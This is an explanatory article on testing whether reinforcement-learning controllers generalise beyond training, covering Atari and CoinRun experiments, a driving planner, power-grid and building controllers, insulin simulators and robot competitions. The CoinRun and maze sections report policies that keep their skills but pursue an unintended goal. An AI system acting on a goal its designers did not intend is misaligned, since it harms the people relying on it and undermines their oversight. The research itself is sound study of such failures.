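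The researchers built their own version of the game so that they could change one thing at a time. They shifted an enemy, removed some enemies, added a segment, filled up to four segments, or changed the player's starting position. The policy did worst when they filled segments or changed the starting position. It mostly stood still, and many games ended before it had covered a single segment. It also consistently overestimated its future reward in the changed games, so its estimates did not indicate that it would do badly.

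To check that the changes were fair, Witty and colleagues trained a separate benchmark policy for each one. The benchmark policies earned 77% of the original policy's normal reward with filled segments and 90% with moved starting positions, so neither change made the game much harder. The benchmark policy for the variant with enemies removed earned only 14%. Removing enemies should make the game easier, so this policy had probably trained badly, and its low score is not evidence that the variant was hard.

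Results from changing the training supported the suspected cause. When each training game began with up to 50 random actions, the policy's reward nearly doubled in all the changed games. Longer training on the standard game made the policy slightly worse at handling changes to the game.

More recent policies still have this weakness. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) tests policies on simplified Atari games, such as a road-crossing game in which all the cars have stopped. It also tests more than 120 people, who did better on the simplified version in 13 of 15 games. IMPALA, the most robust of the standard image-based policies, lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15. Extra difficulty can't explain most of these losses, since people found most of the simplified games easier. But a loss of performance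 doesn't show which shortcut a policy had learned, and some policies may have failed only because the screen looked different.

### Can a training and test split mislead?

Witty and colleagues argue that the usual split between training and test data can mislead in reinforcement learning. In supervised learning, researchers typically have a fixed dataset and set part of it aside. A reinforcement-learning policy collects its own data. If it always takes the same route through Amidar, nearly all its data will come from that route, and so will any tenth held back for testing. An outside tester also may not know which states the policy visited in training, so a state that looks new may be one it has already seen.

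"Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" divides states into three groups. On-policy states are those the policy normally visits. Off-policy states are others it could have reached in training. Unreachable states are valid states that it could not have reached, such as an Amidar board with a segment filled before the first move. A policy that stored the best action for every reachable state could do perfectly in the first two groups without having learned anything general, because only unreachable states are certain to be new to it.

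This is a good objection to splitting recorded experience, but it is much weaker against splitting environments. Kirk and colleagues define the split by context, and the tester runs the whole policy in the test contexts. The board with a filled segment is then a held-out context, and a policy that knows only one route will do badly on it.

*Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024) distinguishes test environments whose starting states were reachable in training from those whose starting states were not. A policy that explored widely may already have practised from the reachable ones, so a tester who splits by environment should also check whether training could have led to the test's starting states.

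### Moving the roadworks in PlanT 2.0

PlanT 2.0, the driving planner that learned by imitating a rule-based expert, is unusually easy to diagnose because it receives a list of objects and a simple road map instead of camera images. Gerstenecker and colleagues could move or delete one object and see how the planned path changed.

The driving planner PlanT 2.0 normally steers around a construction site in its lane. When the site was moved to the opposite lane or to the right side of the road, the planner still swerved as if its own lane were blocked. When the site was back in the planner's lane without its cones, the planner didn't react, even though the main warning sign was still in the lane. It had learned to swerve whenever it detected cones, whether or not anything blocked its lane.

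Next, they placed the car closer to the site. From a moderate distance, the planned path was correct. From close up, the car needed to change lanes more sharply. The planner could not adjust the angle enough, and its path ran into the obstacle. The expert had always changed lanes in much the same way, so the training data contained few examples of sharper turns.

Another incidental cue was the car's own angle. With oncoming traffic in the other lane, the planner should wait behind the obstacle. Rotating the car by about 10 to 15 degrees raised the planned speed to normal driving speed in all four scenes tested, even though traffic was still coming. The expert pulled out only when the road was clear, so in the training data a turned car nearly always meant a clear road.

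The planner also doesn't receive the car's current speed and seems to estimate it from the speed limit. When the researchers raised the limit from 50 to 120 km/h in a scene with a pedestrian, the planner allowed a longer braking distance and stopped closer to the pedestrian. A slow-moving car on a fast road might therefore brake too late. The learned braking and acceleration could also be wrong for a different vehicle, although the researchers did not test one.

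The car driven by PlanT 2.0 sometimes grazed obstacles, and either the planned path or the software that steers along it could have been at fault. The expert uses the same steering software and doesn't graze obstacles, so the fault lies in the path. The expert leaves very little room when it passes an obstacle, so a slightly inaccurate copy of its path can touch one.

These edits are strong evidence about what the planner reacts to. The explanations based on the training data are less certain, because Gerstenecker and colleagues leave retraining on more varied sites and lane changes to future work. They did add training examples in which the car was slightly off its path, so that the planner could learn to recover from small errors. This reduced the effect of the car's angle but did not remove it.

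### The moved coin

A policy can also keep all its skills but use them to pursue the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) first demonstrated this experimentally in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A policy's "goal" here is the outcome that best predicts its behaviour, which need not involve anything like an intention.

"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" describes a test of a policy trained on the video game CoinRun. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, as in the original game. In the test, it was placed at random. The policy still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it usually ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. Moving right had always led to the coin in training, so the reward gave the policy no reason to learn to seek the coin rather than to move right.

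The success rate alone can make this failure look like partial success. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the policy got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but the baseline rate for getting it in passing was 55.50%. The small difference could come from the trained policy being better at staying alive.

Retraining confirmed that the coin's fixed position was the cause. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a policy trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to get them wherever they were placed.

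Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal way to tell a wrong goal from a loss of skill. Write τ for the path the policy took, R for a possible goal and η(R) for that goal's prior probability. The probability of the path for a goal-directed policy is

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

The tester compares this probability with that of the same path under a mixture of arbitrary policies. In a small grid world, the resulting probability of goal-directed behaviour was 0.9999 for a path to the goal's old position, but 0.07 for the path of a policy that had memorised a route and got stuck when its starting position changed. This calculation is impractical in large environments, so testers there have to judge from behaviour.

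In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained policies in three maze tasks, including one where a mouse has to find cheese that is usually in a corner. In two of the tasks, policies given standard training kept pursuing the wrong goal until about 10% of training levels distinguished it from the right one. In the third, the threshold was about 1%. If the cheese is elsewhere in only 1% of levels and scores run from 0 to 1, a policy that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score may therefore never correct that policy.

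Concentrating training on levels with high regret, which tend to be those where the cheese has moved, usually helped. The best version worked in all three tasks even when only 0.001% of the original levels were revealing, but it relied on a program that calculated the best possible score for each level. One version that used estimated scores instead did worse than standard training in a task about collecting keys and opening chests.

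A policy's goal can also depend on earlier stages of training. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 policies to reach objects with particular colours and shapes, most of them in two stages with different objects. They then had each policy choose between objects in 276 pairs. A simple ranking based on some pairs predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the others, so the choices were fairly consistent. Preferences from the first stage often persisted after the second, so a tester who knows only the latest training task might overlook them.

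In those experiments, shape usually mattered more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in a different maze task, where a policy trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Testers can't safely assume which feature a policy has learned, so they need to separate the features and test each one.

### Kenton and colleagues on dangerous failures

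A car that hits a wall has failed much more seriously than one that stops too early. *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (Kenton, Filos and colleagues, 2019) examined whether a policy that had met a danger in training would avoid it in new environments. It counted touching lava, a catastrophe, separately from running out of time, an acceptable failure.

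Their first environment was a 5-by-5 grid with one goal, one lava cell and a limit of 50 steps. In one version the policy saw the whole grid, and in a harder version, "Reveal", it uncovered the grid as it moved. They trained policies on up to 1,000 grids and tested them on unseen grids from the same generator. The basic method was DQN, in which a network estimates the future reward of each action and the policy takes the action with the highest estimate.

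Even when DQN performed almost perfectly on its 1,000 training grids, it sometimes moved into the lava on new ones. The researchers published the catastrophe rates only as graphs. In a workshop version by Kenton and colleagues, the graph's scale for unseen Reveal grids runs from 0 to 9%, so the rates were fairly low, but too high to ignore if each catastrophe means a wrecked machine.

Two changes reduced the number of catastrophes without eliminating them. The first was to average the estimates of an ensemble of nine networks, each trained separately from different random starting weights. One network might wrongly give a high value to stepping into the lava, but the average is less likely to. The second was to add a blocker, a classifier trained on a record of which actions had led to lava. When the blocker classified an action as too dangerous, the policy tried its next-best action, and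 if the blocker rejected every action, the run ended. With more than 100 training grids, the policy with the blocker solved fewer new grids than plain DQN, possibly because the blocker rejected too many safe actions.

The second environment was a simplified CoinRun with lava as the only obstacle. Kenton and colleagues trained five PPO policies for each training set size (10, 25, 50 and 200 levels) and combined each group of five by majority vote or by averaging. Neither method significantly reduced catastrophes compared with a single policy, although there was a slight improvement with 10 training levels. They report no CoinRun results for the blocker.

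The difference probably comes from the time between the mistake and the catastrophe. In the grid, the policy touches the lava one step after choosing the wrong action, so correcting that action prevents the catastrophe. In CoinRun, a jump can take about five steps to land in the lava and the character cannot change course in the air, so a blocker that recognises only the last action before the lava would act too late.

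OATML, the Oxford research group behind the study, also suspects that combining an ensemble's policies anew at every step can produce an incoherent sequence of actions. If one policy favours a long jump and another a short one, the mixture may be worse than either. This doesn't matter in the grid, where each move is complete in itself. The explanation is plausible, but the group did not test it. One test would be to let a single member of the ensemble control each whole jump and see whether catastrophes become rarer.

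### Disagreement as a warning

Kenton and colleagues then used the CoinRun ensemble to predict catastrophes, so that the policy could ask a person for help. Each of the five policies came with a value function, which estimates future reward. The warning score combined the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the five estimates:

U = aμ + bσ

Here a and b are adjustable weights, and the standard deviation measures how much the estimates disagree. The system asks for help when U crosses a threshold. In tests on 1,000 new levels, including the standard deviation improved predictions of a catastrophe in the next step for policies trained on 10 levels. It helped less when policies were trained on more levels, or when the task was to predict a catastrophe within the next ten steps.

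The one-step warning has limited practical value in this game because the character is usually already in the air, where a person could not change its course either. A useful warning has to come before the jump, and the predictions were less accurate that far ahead.

Newer evidence suggests that disagreement between networks is a less reliable warning far from the training conditions, where a warning matters most. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) tested five networks that predict what will happen next in an environment. The correlation between their disagreement and their actual error was 0.678 in situations typical of the task, but only 0.027 in situations produced by random behaviour. *State Combinatorial Generalization In Decision Making With Conditional Diffusion Models* (2025) offers a possible reason. It found that a value network gave similar estimates for familiar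 states and for unfamiliar combinations of objects. If every network in an ensemble does this, their estimates will agree even though they are all wrong.

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun policy ask an expert for help when it was uncertain, in levels where the coin was placed at random. Asking for help raised the policy's score, but the policy mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. Asking at random times worked better than asking when the policy was uncertain about its action, and about as well as using an anomaly detector to decide when to ask.

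The analysis suggests that the policy's network did not represent the coin, because training had never required it. If so, no warning calculated from the network's internal state can detect that the coin has moved. The information was available on the screen, though. A helper trained on the test levels with the raw images triggered a request for help in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent.

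*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) combines two warning signs of robot failure: a series of unfamiliar observations and high uncertainty about the next action. Using both should catch more failures than using either alone. But it detects unfamiliar observations using the part of the policy's network that processes them, so it could miss anything that part has learned to discard. *YRC-Bench* (2025) offers a common set of tasks and simulated experts for comparing rules about when to ask for help.

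### Telling a cause from a plausible story

It is easy to find a plausible but wrong explanation for a failure. In the video game Pong, the computer opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, and Blüml and colleagues explain that a trained policy uses this paddle to estimate the height of the ball. When they made the opponent stand still while the ball travelled back, the policy's performance dropped, even though the ball was in plain view. Researchers often use importance maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect a policy's output. For Pong, these highlight the ball and both paddles, which could lead researchers to conclude wrongly that the policy tracks all the relevant objects.

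*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) reviewed how researchers use saliency maps and found that their explanations were often subjective and impossible to falsify. It recommends using the maps to suggest hypotheses, then testing these by changing the game the controller plays.

*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) inspects a policy, represented as a readable decision tree, before testing it in a changed environment. The goal and the lava had stayed in the same places throughout training, and the tree suggested that the policy had not learned to look for the goal. Moving the goal and the lava confirmed this, because the policy got stuck. The study calls the failure goal misgeneralisation, but getting stuck looks more like following a memorised route than competently pursuing a wrong goal.

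The most informative change is one for which rival explanations predict different results. In the moved-coin experiment, the policy might have learned to keep moving right or to go to the wall where the coin used to be, and both explanations fit the original test. Langosco and colleagues therefore made the end wall permeable. The policy went straight through it in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, which rules out the wall as its destination. The value function would have suggested the opposite, since its estimates were highest next to the wall.

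The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses the moved coin as its example of goal misgeneralisation, and describes the agent as going to the coin's original location. That is accurate for the original test, but the permeable-wall test shows that "keep moving right" better describes what the policy learned.

A tester who can't edit a controller's inputs can still build a variant that separates two explanations. The water tank could have overflowed because the policy times the filling, or because it reads the gauge but reacts too slowly when the water rises fast. If a weaker pump raised the water by only 1 centimetre a second, a policy that times the filling would stop the pump after 85 seconds, at 0.85 metres, while one that reads the gauge would fill the tank to about 1.7 metres. The tester should write down both predictions before running the test.

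## Testing closer to real use in power, buildings, medicine and robotics

Suppose engineers repair the water-tank controller so that it stops the pump at a gauge reading of 1.5 metres. The worst simulated peak is then 1.90 metres, 10 centimetres below the rim. In the simulation, the flow stops as soon as the controller sends the "off" command, but the real valve takes 5 seconds to close and may let water through at nearly the full rate until then. This could raise the peak by as much as 20 centimetres, enough to make the tank overflow.

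More variants from the same simulator would not reveal the problem, because its valve closes instantly in training and testing alike. The loss of performance between training and real use has two parts:

J_train − J_real = (J_train − J_test) + (J_test − J_real)

J_train and J_test are the average scores in the simulated training and test environments, and J_real is the average score in real use. Tests on unseen variants measure only the difference between J_train and J_test. To estimate the difference between J_test and J_real, testers need evidence from outside the training simulator.

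### Five steps towards real use

| Step | What it adds | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| New variants in the training simulator | New values, layouts and events | Errors in the simulator itself |
| A more faithful simulator | Effects the first one left out, such as delays and failed commands | Effects that nobody modelled |
| Recorded data | Real sensor readings and real demand | The results of actions that nobody took |
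| Hardware in a safe setting | Real motors, delays, heat and wear | Conditions outside the laboratory |
| Limited use | Real users over weeks or months | Rare events and other sites |

Recordings made while a float switch ran the tank would show how users open and close their taps, but not how high the water would have risen if the pump had stayed on longer. For the hardware step, the company could build a small tank with an overflow drain. For limited use, it could install the controller at one site and keep a mechanical switch that cuts the pump's power at 1.9 metres. Whenever that switch cuts the power, the controller has failed, even though no water spills.

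### A shielded controller on unseen power grids

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) trains a controller on a small simulated grid and runs it on other simulated grids without retraining. A learned policy proposes either doing nothing or disconnecting one power line. A safety shield then simulates the next time step. If any line would carry more than 98% of its limit, the shield blocks the action and the controller does nothing.

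On the first unseen grid, the controller survived an average of 190.2 of a possible 200 steps over 20 runs. If each step lasted five minutes, as in the 2020 L2RPN competition, 200 steps would take less than 17 hours, but runs in that competition lasted a week.

The average also leaves the failure rate unclear. The 20 runs fell a total of 196 steps short. One run might have collapsed after 4 steps while the other 19 finished, a failure rate of 5% with a 95% upper bound of about 22%. Or all 20 might have collapsed about 10 steps before the end, a failure rate of 100%. In either case, 20 runs on one grid are hardly any evidence about how the controller would do on a third grid.

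On a larger unseen grid, the controller survived all 200 steps in every run, but so did the simpler versions Malik tested for comparison.

| Version | Average steps survived | Average peak line load (1 = limit) | Blocked actions per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-layer policy, no shield | 200 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Shield only | 200 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
| Two-layer policy, no shield | 200 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Two-layer policy with shield | 200 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

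According to the paper's appendix, the shield-only version chooses actions at random, so this test was too easy to show any benefit from learning. The full version did have the lowest peak load, but only by 0.01. The table omits the obvious comparison, a controller that never acts, which L2RPN used as the zero point of its scores. Malik's default is five runs per result, and five successes in five runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%.

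The versions did differ when Malik forced a line out of service on the small training grid. Over 20 runs, the single-layer policy lasted 50 steps on average, a single-layer policy with a shield lasted 158, and the full controller lasted all 200. This is reasonable evidence that the design helps with outages on a familiar grid. Forcing outages on the unseen grids would show whether the benefit transfers.

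The paper also shows signs of careless preparation. The larger grid has 59 lines in one part of the paper and 118 connection points in another, but connecting 118 points takes at least 117 lines. The text still contains an instruction to replace two figures.

A more basic limitation is that the shield forecasts with the same simulator that then computes the outcome. A real grid has no such simulator, and Malik acknowledges that the shield would need a fast, reliable approximation.

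### 6,000 simulated buildings

*Building2Building* (Taboga, Veilleux and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger set of environments for heating, ventilation and air conditioning. Released in July 2026, it has 1,000 simulated buildings of each of six types: houses, restaurants, warehouses, shops, small offices and medium offices. A tenth of the buildings are for testing, with the same mix of locations as the rest. Its tasks change the goal, the building's physics, the equipment under control, or the type of building.

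In one experiment, policies had to hold a constant temperature in 100 test houses over 90 winter days, with no penalty for energy use. The researchers trained a specialist policy on each test house. They also trained general policies on other houses, switching to a new house after every episode. Some of the general policies received extra information about the house, such as its floor area and year of construction.

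The specialists did best, followed by the general policies with the extra information. The specialists controlled all 100 houses consistently, which shows that every house could be controlled. The general policies usually kept the temperature near the target but failed badly in a few houses. The main comparison uses the median score, which barely reflects such failures.

In a second experiment, a single policy learned to control four types of building with different sensors and equipment. It beat a conventional reactive controller in some of the 20 unseen buildings and lost in others. Taboga and colleagues had tuned the conventional controller on test buildings, which makes the learned policy's wins more impressive, but they had used the same settings for all buildings of one type in one climate zone.

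Both experiments with general policies covered only winter, and other results suggest that the season matters. When the researchers trained a separate policy for each of eight houses, again with a constant temperature and no energy penalty, these policies beat the conventional controller in every house in one season but in none of them in the other.

Training and testing both used the EnergyPlus simulator, so testing on the held-out buildings can't reveal errors in its physics. Taboga and colleagues cite an earlier study in which policies went directly from EnergyPlus to a real building, but engineers had calibrated that simulation to the building. The researchers also cite a review of more than a hundred field deployments of advanced building controls, which found inconsistent savings.

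*CityLearn v3*, a successor to the simulator used in the 2020 CityLearn competition, is an example of the second step. Fonseca, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) drew its requirements partly from a project with nine houses, an office building, a factory and more than 20 car chargers. Its simulated meters can stop reporting, commands can get lost and batteries can become unavailable. The simulator records both the action a controller requested and the one the equipment carried out. If a controller tries to charge a car that has already left, the log shows the request and an applied power of zero.

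These records help testers interpret a low electricity bill, which might just mean that cars left without enough charge. The length of the time step matters too. A device that draws 12 kilowatts for five minutes and nothing for the rest of the hour averages 1 kilowatt, so an hourly simulation calculates the energy use correctly but misses a peak that could exceed the building's limit.

### Insulin for virtual patients

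Insulin lowers blood glucose, so too little leaves it high and too much can quickly make it dangerously low. The usual target range is 70 to 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL).

In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) tested eight algorithms designed to respect safety limits. Each policy recommended insulin doses and meals. The researchers trained policies for three age groups and three combinations of diabetes type and treatment, each on a single virtual patient. They then tested each policy on nine unseen virtual patients for seven simulated days. The table gives the average time in the target glucose range and a risk index that rises when glucose is too low or too high.

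| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient (%) | Time in range, unseen patients (%) | Risk, training patient | Risk, unseen patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3 | 76.7 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| CUP | 89.4 | 77.7 | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1 | 75.4 | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| CRPO | 84.9 | 74.5 | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3 | 75.2 | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| RCPO | 83.0 | 74.1 | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8 | 74.4 | 4.8 | 6.6 |
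| PCPO | 36.7 | 38.8 | 20.3 | 20.0 |

CUP was the best algorithm on the training patients, but its time outside the range rose from about 2.6 hours a day on those patients to 5.4 on unseen ones. PCPO had no generalisation gap because it did just as badly on the patients it trained on. The other seven met the researchers' example limits on the training patients (a time in range above 80% and a risk index below 5) but failed both on unseen patients.

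Some unseen patients may simply be harder to treat. Training a specialist for each of them, as in the houses experiment, would show how much of the drop comes from unfamiliarity. *A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning* (2025) trained a separate policy for every virtual patient. Its median time in range was 87.45%, with 0.75% of the time below the range and almost no severe episodes. The two studies used different set-ups, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Each policy was also tested on the patient it was trained on, so it shouldn't be expected to do as well on a new one.

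Kwon and colleagues also tested a shield that forecasts a patient's glucose and discourages doses likely to take it out of range. For type 2 diabetes with an insulin pump, the shield raised CPO's time in range by 13.5 points to 95.1%, and PPO-Lag's by 14.2 points to 93.0%. For type 1, Kwon and colleagues report an average gain of 6.08 points, but the eight gains in their table average 4.5. Leaving out CUP and PCPO, the two algorithms the shield didn't help, gives an average close to 6.08. For type 2 without a pump, the shield made glucose more variable under three algorithms, even though time in range rose.

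The shield's forecasting model was trained on data from the same simulator used to test it. These gains therefore show that the shield can handle new simulated patients, but not that it could forecast a real person's glucose equally well.

### When recorded data is misleading

Hospitals can't try untested policies on patients, so researchers usually train and evaluate treatment policies on historical records. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviewed 50 studies of such policies. Three tested a policy in a prospective human trial, two used a simulator, and 45 relied entirely on historical data.

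Of the 50 studies, 43 had converted the records to regular time intervals, often by averaging the values in each block of a few hours. This can make an effect appear to come before its cause. Suppose a patient's glucose spikes at 1.50 pm and a nurse raises the insulin at 2.04 pm. With four-hour blocks starting at noon, both events fall in the same block. The usual method pairs each block's insulin with the glucose from the previous block, so the nurse seems to have raised the insulin before the spike. Frost and colleagues found that this reversed the order of more than 70% of the pairs of glucose readings and insulin changes they examined in intensive-care records.

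To measure the consequences, the researchers used 30 virtual patients: 18 for training, 6 for tuning and 6 for testing. A moderately good policy stood in for the clinician and made decisions at irregular times. They trained new policies on the resulting records, either with the original timing or after averaging, and then ran these policies on the six test patients.

With the original timing, the two learning methods designed to improve on the recorded treatment did so. When the data were averaged over four hours, every method did worse than the simulated clinician, and scores fell by up to 60%. A run ended early if glucose dropped below 10 mg/dL or rose above 600 mg/dL. After averaging, this happened in nearly every run of the simplest method, which copies the recorded actions.

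An evaluation based on the averaged records did not reveal the problem, predicting scores 1.5 to 3 times as high as the policies achieved. The same kind of evaluation was fairly accurate with the original timing, so recorded data can be useful if the processing preserves the order of events. However, these records came from a simulator and were far more plentiful and regular than a hospital's. Frost and colleagues repeated training 50 times for each condition, but the results come from only six test patients.

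### What virtual patients leave out

The best-known virtual patients come from the UVA/Padova simulator. *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development* reports that the US Food and Drug Administration accepted it in 2008 as a substitute for animal trials of insulin-control algorithms. The acceptance did not extend to human trials. The simulator modelled errors in glucose sensors and pumps, and its original population had 300 virtual patients.

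According to *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes*, the 2008 and 2013 versions left out changes in insulin sensitivity during the day, so the same meal had the same effect at breakfast and dinner. A policy could pass on all 300 patients without being tested on the early-morning rise in glucose that many people with diabetes have. The 2017 version added both effects.

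Kwon and colleagues allow for patients who don't always follow recommendations, but they warn that unannounced meals or acute stress could make their shield's forecasts wrong. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tail-Risk-Aware Model Predictive Control for Hypoglycemia Mitigation in Automated Insulin Delivery* that averages can hide danger even within the simulator. If eight patients never have low glucose and a ninth has it 9% of the time, the average is only 1%, even though the ninth patient has low glucose for more than two hours a day.

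### A real double pendulum

Robots are easier to test physically, so several studies can compare simulated and real results. *Reinforcement Learning for Robust Athletic Intelligence* (Wiebe, Turcato and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition held at a robotics conference in 2024. The controllers had to swing a two-link pendulum upright and balance it while random forces disturbed both joints. The main motor is at the elbow in the "acrobot" task and at the shoulder in the "pendubot" task. Each of the four finalists had ten real trials per task.

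| Controller | Acrobot: simulated score | Acrobot: real successes | Pendubot: simulated score | Pendubot: real successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HistorySAC | 0.66 | 1 of 10 | 0.68 | 7 of 10 |
| AR-EAPO | 0.63 | 8 of 10 | 0.66 | 10 of 10 |
| EvolSAC | 0.52 | 0 of 10 | 0.60 | 2 of 10 |
| MC-PILCO | 0.31 | 10 of 10 | 0.48 | 10 of 10 |

HistorySAC had the highest simulated score on both tasks. On the real acrobot, it succeeded once, while the controller with the lowest simulated score succeeded every time.

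MC-PILCO's team retrained it for the real pendulum using data recorded there, so the policy in the real trials was not the one that scored low in simulation. Its result therefore doesn't show that a policy that does poorly in simulation can excel on hardware. AR-EAPO is a better example of direct transfer because it learned only in simulation. EvolSAC may have scored low partly because its team couldn't be there to adjust it.

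The organisers also scored robustness in simulation by varying the pendulum's properties and adding noise and delays. This score correctly ranked AR-EAPO first on the pendubot. On the acrobot, it ranked HistorySAC first, by 0.75 to 0.73, and so did not predict the nine failures.

The successes need the same caution as the failures, because ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. The difference between 10 and 8 successes on the acrobot could easily be chance, and the final scores of MC-PILCO and AR-EAPO differed by no more than 0.02 on both tasks. HistorySAC's failure on the acrobot is much less likely to be chance.

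### Robot air hockey

*A Retrospective on the Robot Air Hockey Challenge*, by Liu, Günster and colleagues, describes how the 2023 competition used a second simulator to imitate the move to reality. Teams developed their controllers in an ideal simulator, and the organisers evaluated them in an altered one, where the robot arm behaved slightly differently, sensors were noisy, airflow disturbed the puck and the tracking system sometimes lost track of it.

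When the organisers turned on these problems one at a time, tracking loss and the disturbed puck reduced performance the most. The differences in the arm had little effect because the low-level control corrected for them. Tests that varied only the arm's physical properties would have missed the main difficulties.

The top three teams then moved to real robots. Information and commands arrived about 40 milliseconds, or two control steps, late. A puck moving at 2 metres a second travels 8 centimetres in that time. The organisers added a safety layer and tuned the controllers by hand, but every team still did considerably worse than in simulation.

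Liu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the altered simulator closely predicted real results, but the evidence is thin. They recorded two full games on real robots, one fewer than three teams need to play each other once. The simulated winner, AiRLIHockey, reportedly also did best on the real robots, so the simulator seems to have predicted first place correctly. Two games can't confirm the rest of the order, especially as second and third place were only one point apart in the simulated tournament. AiRLIHockey relied mainly on conventional planning and used learning in a supporting role, so its success is only partly evidence about learned controllers.

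### A quadrotor with hot motors

The older Neuroflight project trained dozens of policies in simulation to fly small four-rotor aircraft, but only one was controllable in the air. *How to train your quadrotor* (Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues, 2020) compares that policy with the paper's own method, RE+AL, and with a conventional PID controller, which corrects errors using a simple fixed formula. The table gives each controller's average error in following commanded rotation speeds.

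| Controller | Error in simulation (°/s) | Error in flight (°/s) | Motor current in flight (amps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 11.41 | 5.01 | 8.07 |
| Neuroflight | 7.30 | 5.19 | 22.87 |
| RE+AL | 6.75 | 4.20 | 5.86 |

RE+AL performed best in both simulation and flight. Neuroflight beat the PID controller in simulation but fell slightly behind it in flight. That reversal is partly because the researchers tuned the PID controller separately for simulation and flight. The pilot's commands also differed from the simulated ones, so the lower errors in flight don't mean that flying was easier for the controllers.

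Neuroflight's tracking error in flight was close to the others', but its motors drew almost four times as much current as RE+AL's. Its commands oscillated rapidly, and the motors overheated so badly that the researchers had to cut its tests short. The simulated tracking error could not have revealed these problems.

RE+AL's advantage over the PID controller is less certain. The difference in flight error was 0.81 degrees per second, smaller than the spread of 1.14 in RE+AL's own results. Mysore and colleagues also found that longer training improved scores in simulation but often made real flight worse, so they stopped training early. This was sensible, but it meant they used the aircraft to tune the method.

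RE+AL ranked first both in simulation and on hardware, but the simulated scores did not show that Neuroflight's motors would overheat. The J-turn tests had a similar problem because the simulated car turned round much as the real one did but hardly rolled.

### Language models and a simulated humanoid

General-purpose language models can now control robots too. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) tested them on ten household and industrial tasks with a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid. Its November article *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* reports that the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, although it wasn't built specifically to control robots.

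If the 100 episodes were independent, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points. But they cover only ten tasks. If each task had ten episodes, and results within a task had a correlation of 0.5, the 100 episodes would give about as much information as 18 independent ones, and the margin of error for new tasks would be about 22 points. The test also used no physical robot, so it did not measure how well the skill would transfer to one.

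The result may depend on how the model gives its commands. The AI company Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints directly, but could complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervised a controller that had already learned to move the robot. A humanoid's success rate therefore measures the model and its control method together, and replacing either one makes a new controller that has to be tested again.

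## Deciding whether the controller may be used

Tests measure how often a controller fails under particular conditions. To decide whether to install it at a given site, a company lists the conditions in which the controller may run and checks each one against the test results.

### Permitted conditions and a decision table

Engineers call the permitted conditions the operational design domain. *Can you trust your Agent?* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2024) makes defining this domain the first step in monitoring a learned controller, since every later safety claim depends on it. For the water tank, the domain might allow one tank per pump, demand of up to 20 litres a second and a gauge lag of up to 5 seconds. An installer can check a site against those limits, but not against a phrase like "normal conditions".

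The company should permit only the uses that the tests covered. In the J-turn study, for example, the simulated road had no obstacles or other vehicles. A car would need a J-turn when something is in its way, so even a perfect pass rate on that road would not justify using the manoeuvre in traffic.

The figures in the next table are invented. The tester has added the slow valve to the simulator and runs the repaired controller once in each of many new tanks. The company chose the groups of tanks beforehand, and it accepts a group only if the 95% upper bound on that group's overflow rate is at most 1%. For comparison, the tester also runs a float switch in the same tanks.

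| Conditions | Runs | Overflows | Upper bound | Overflows with float switch | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tank, gauge lag up to 5 seconds | 400 | 0 | 0.75% | 0 | Permit |
| One tank, gauge lag of 5 to 10 seconds | 400 | 31 | 10% | 0 | Exclude, or retrain |
| Two tanks on one pipe | 40 | 0 | 7.2% | 0 | Exclude until tested further |
| Leaking tank | 0 | – | None | – | Exclude |

The controller may be used only at sites where the gauge lag is 5 seconds or less, which installers can measure at each site. If most customers have slower gauges, this restriction would leave few buyers, and the company should retrain the controller. The float switch had no failures on the slow-gauge tanks, which shows that those tanks can be controlled. The two-tank group had no failures either, but 40 runs are too few to show that the controller is reliable there.

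Tanks run by the float switch never overflow, so the learned controller needs another advantage, such as using less electricity. Without one, the company should reject it, even for the tanks where it passed. Because all these runs are simulated, the company also needs evidence from real valves and gauges before it permits the controller's use on any tank.

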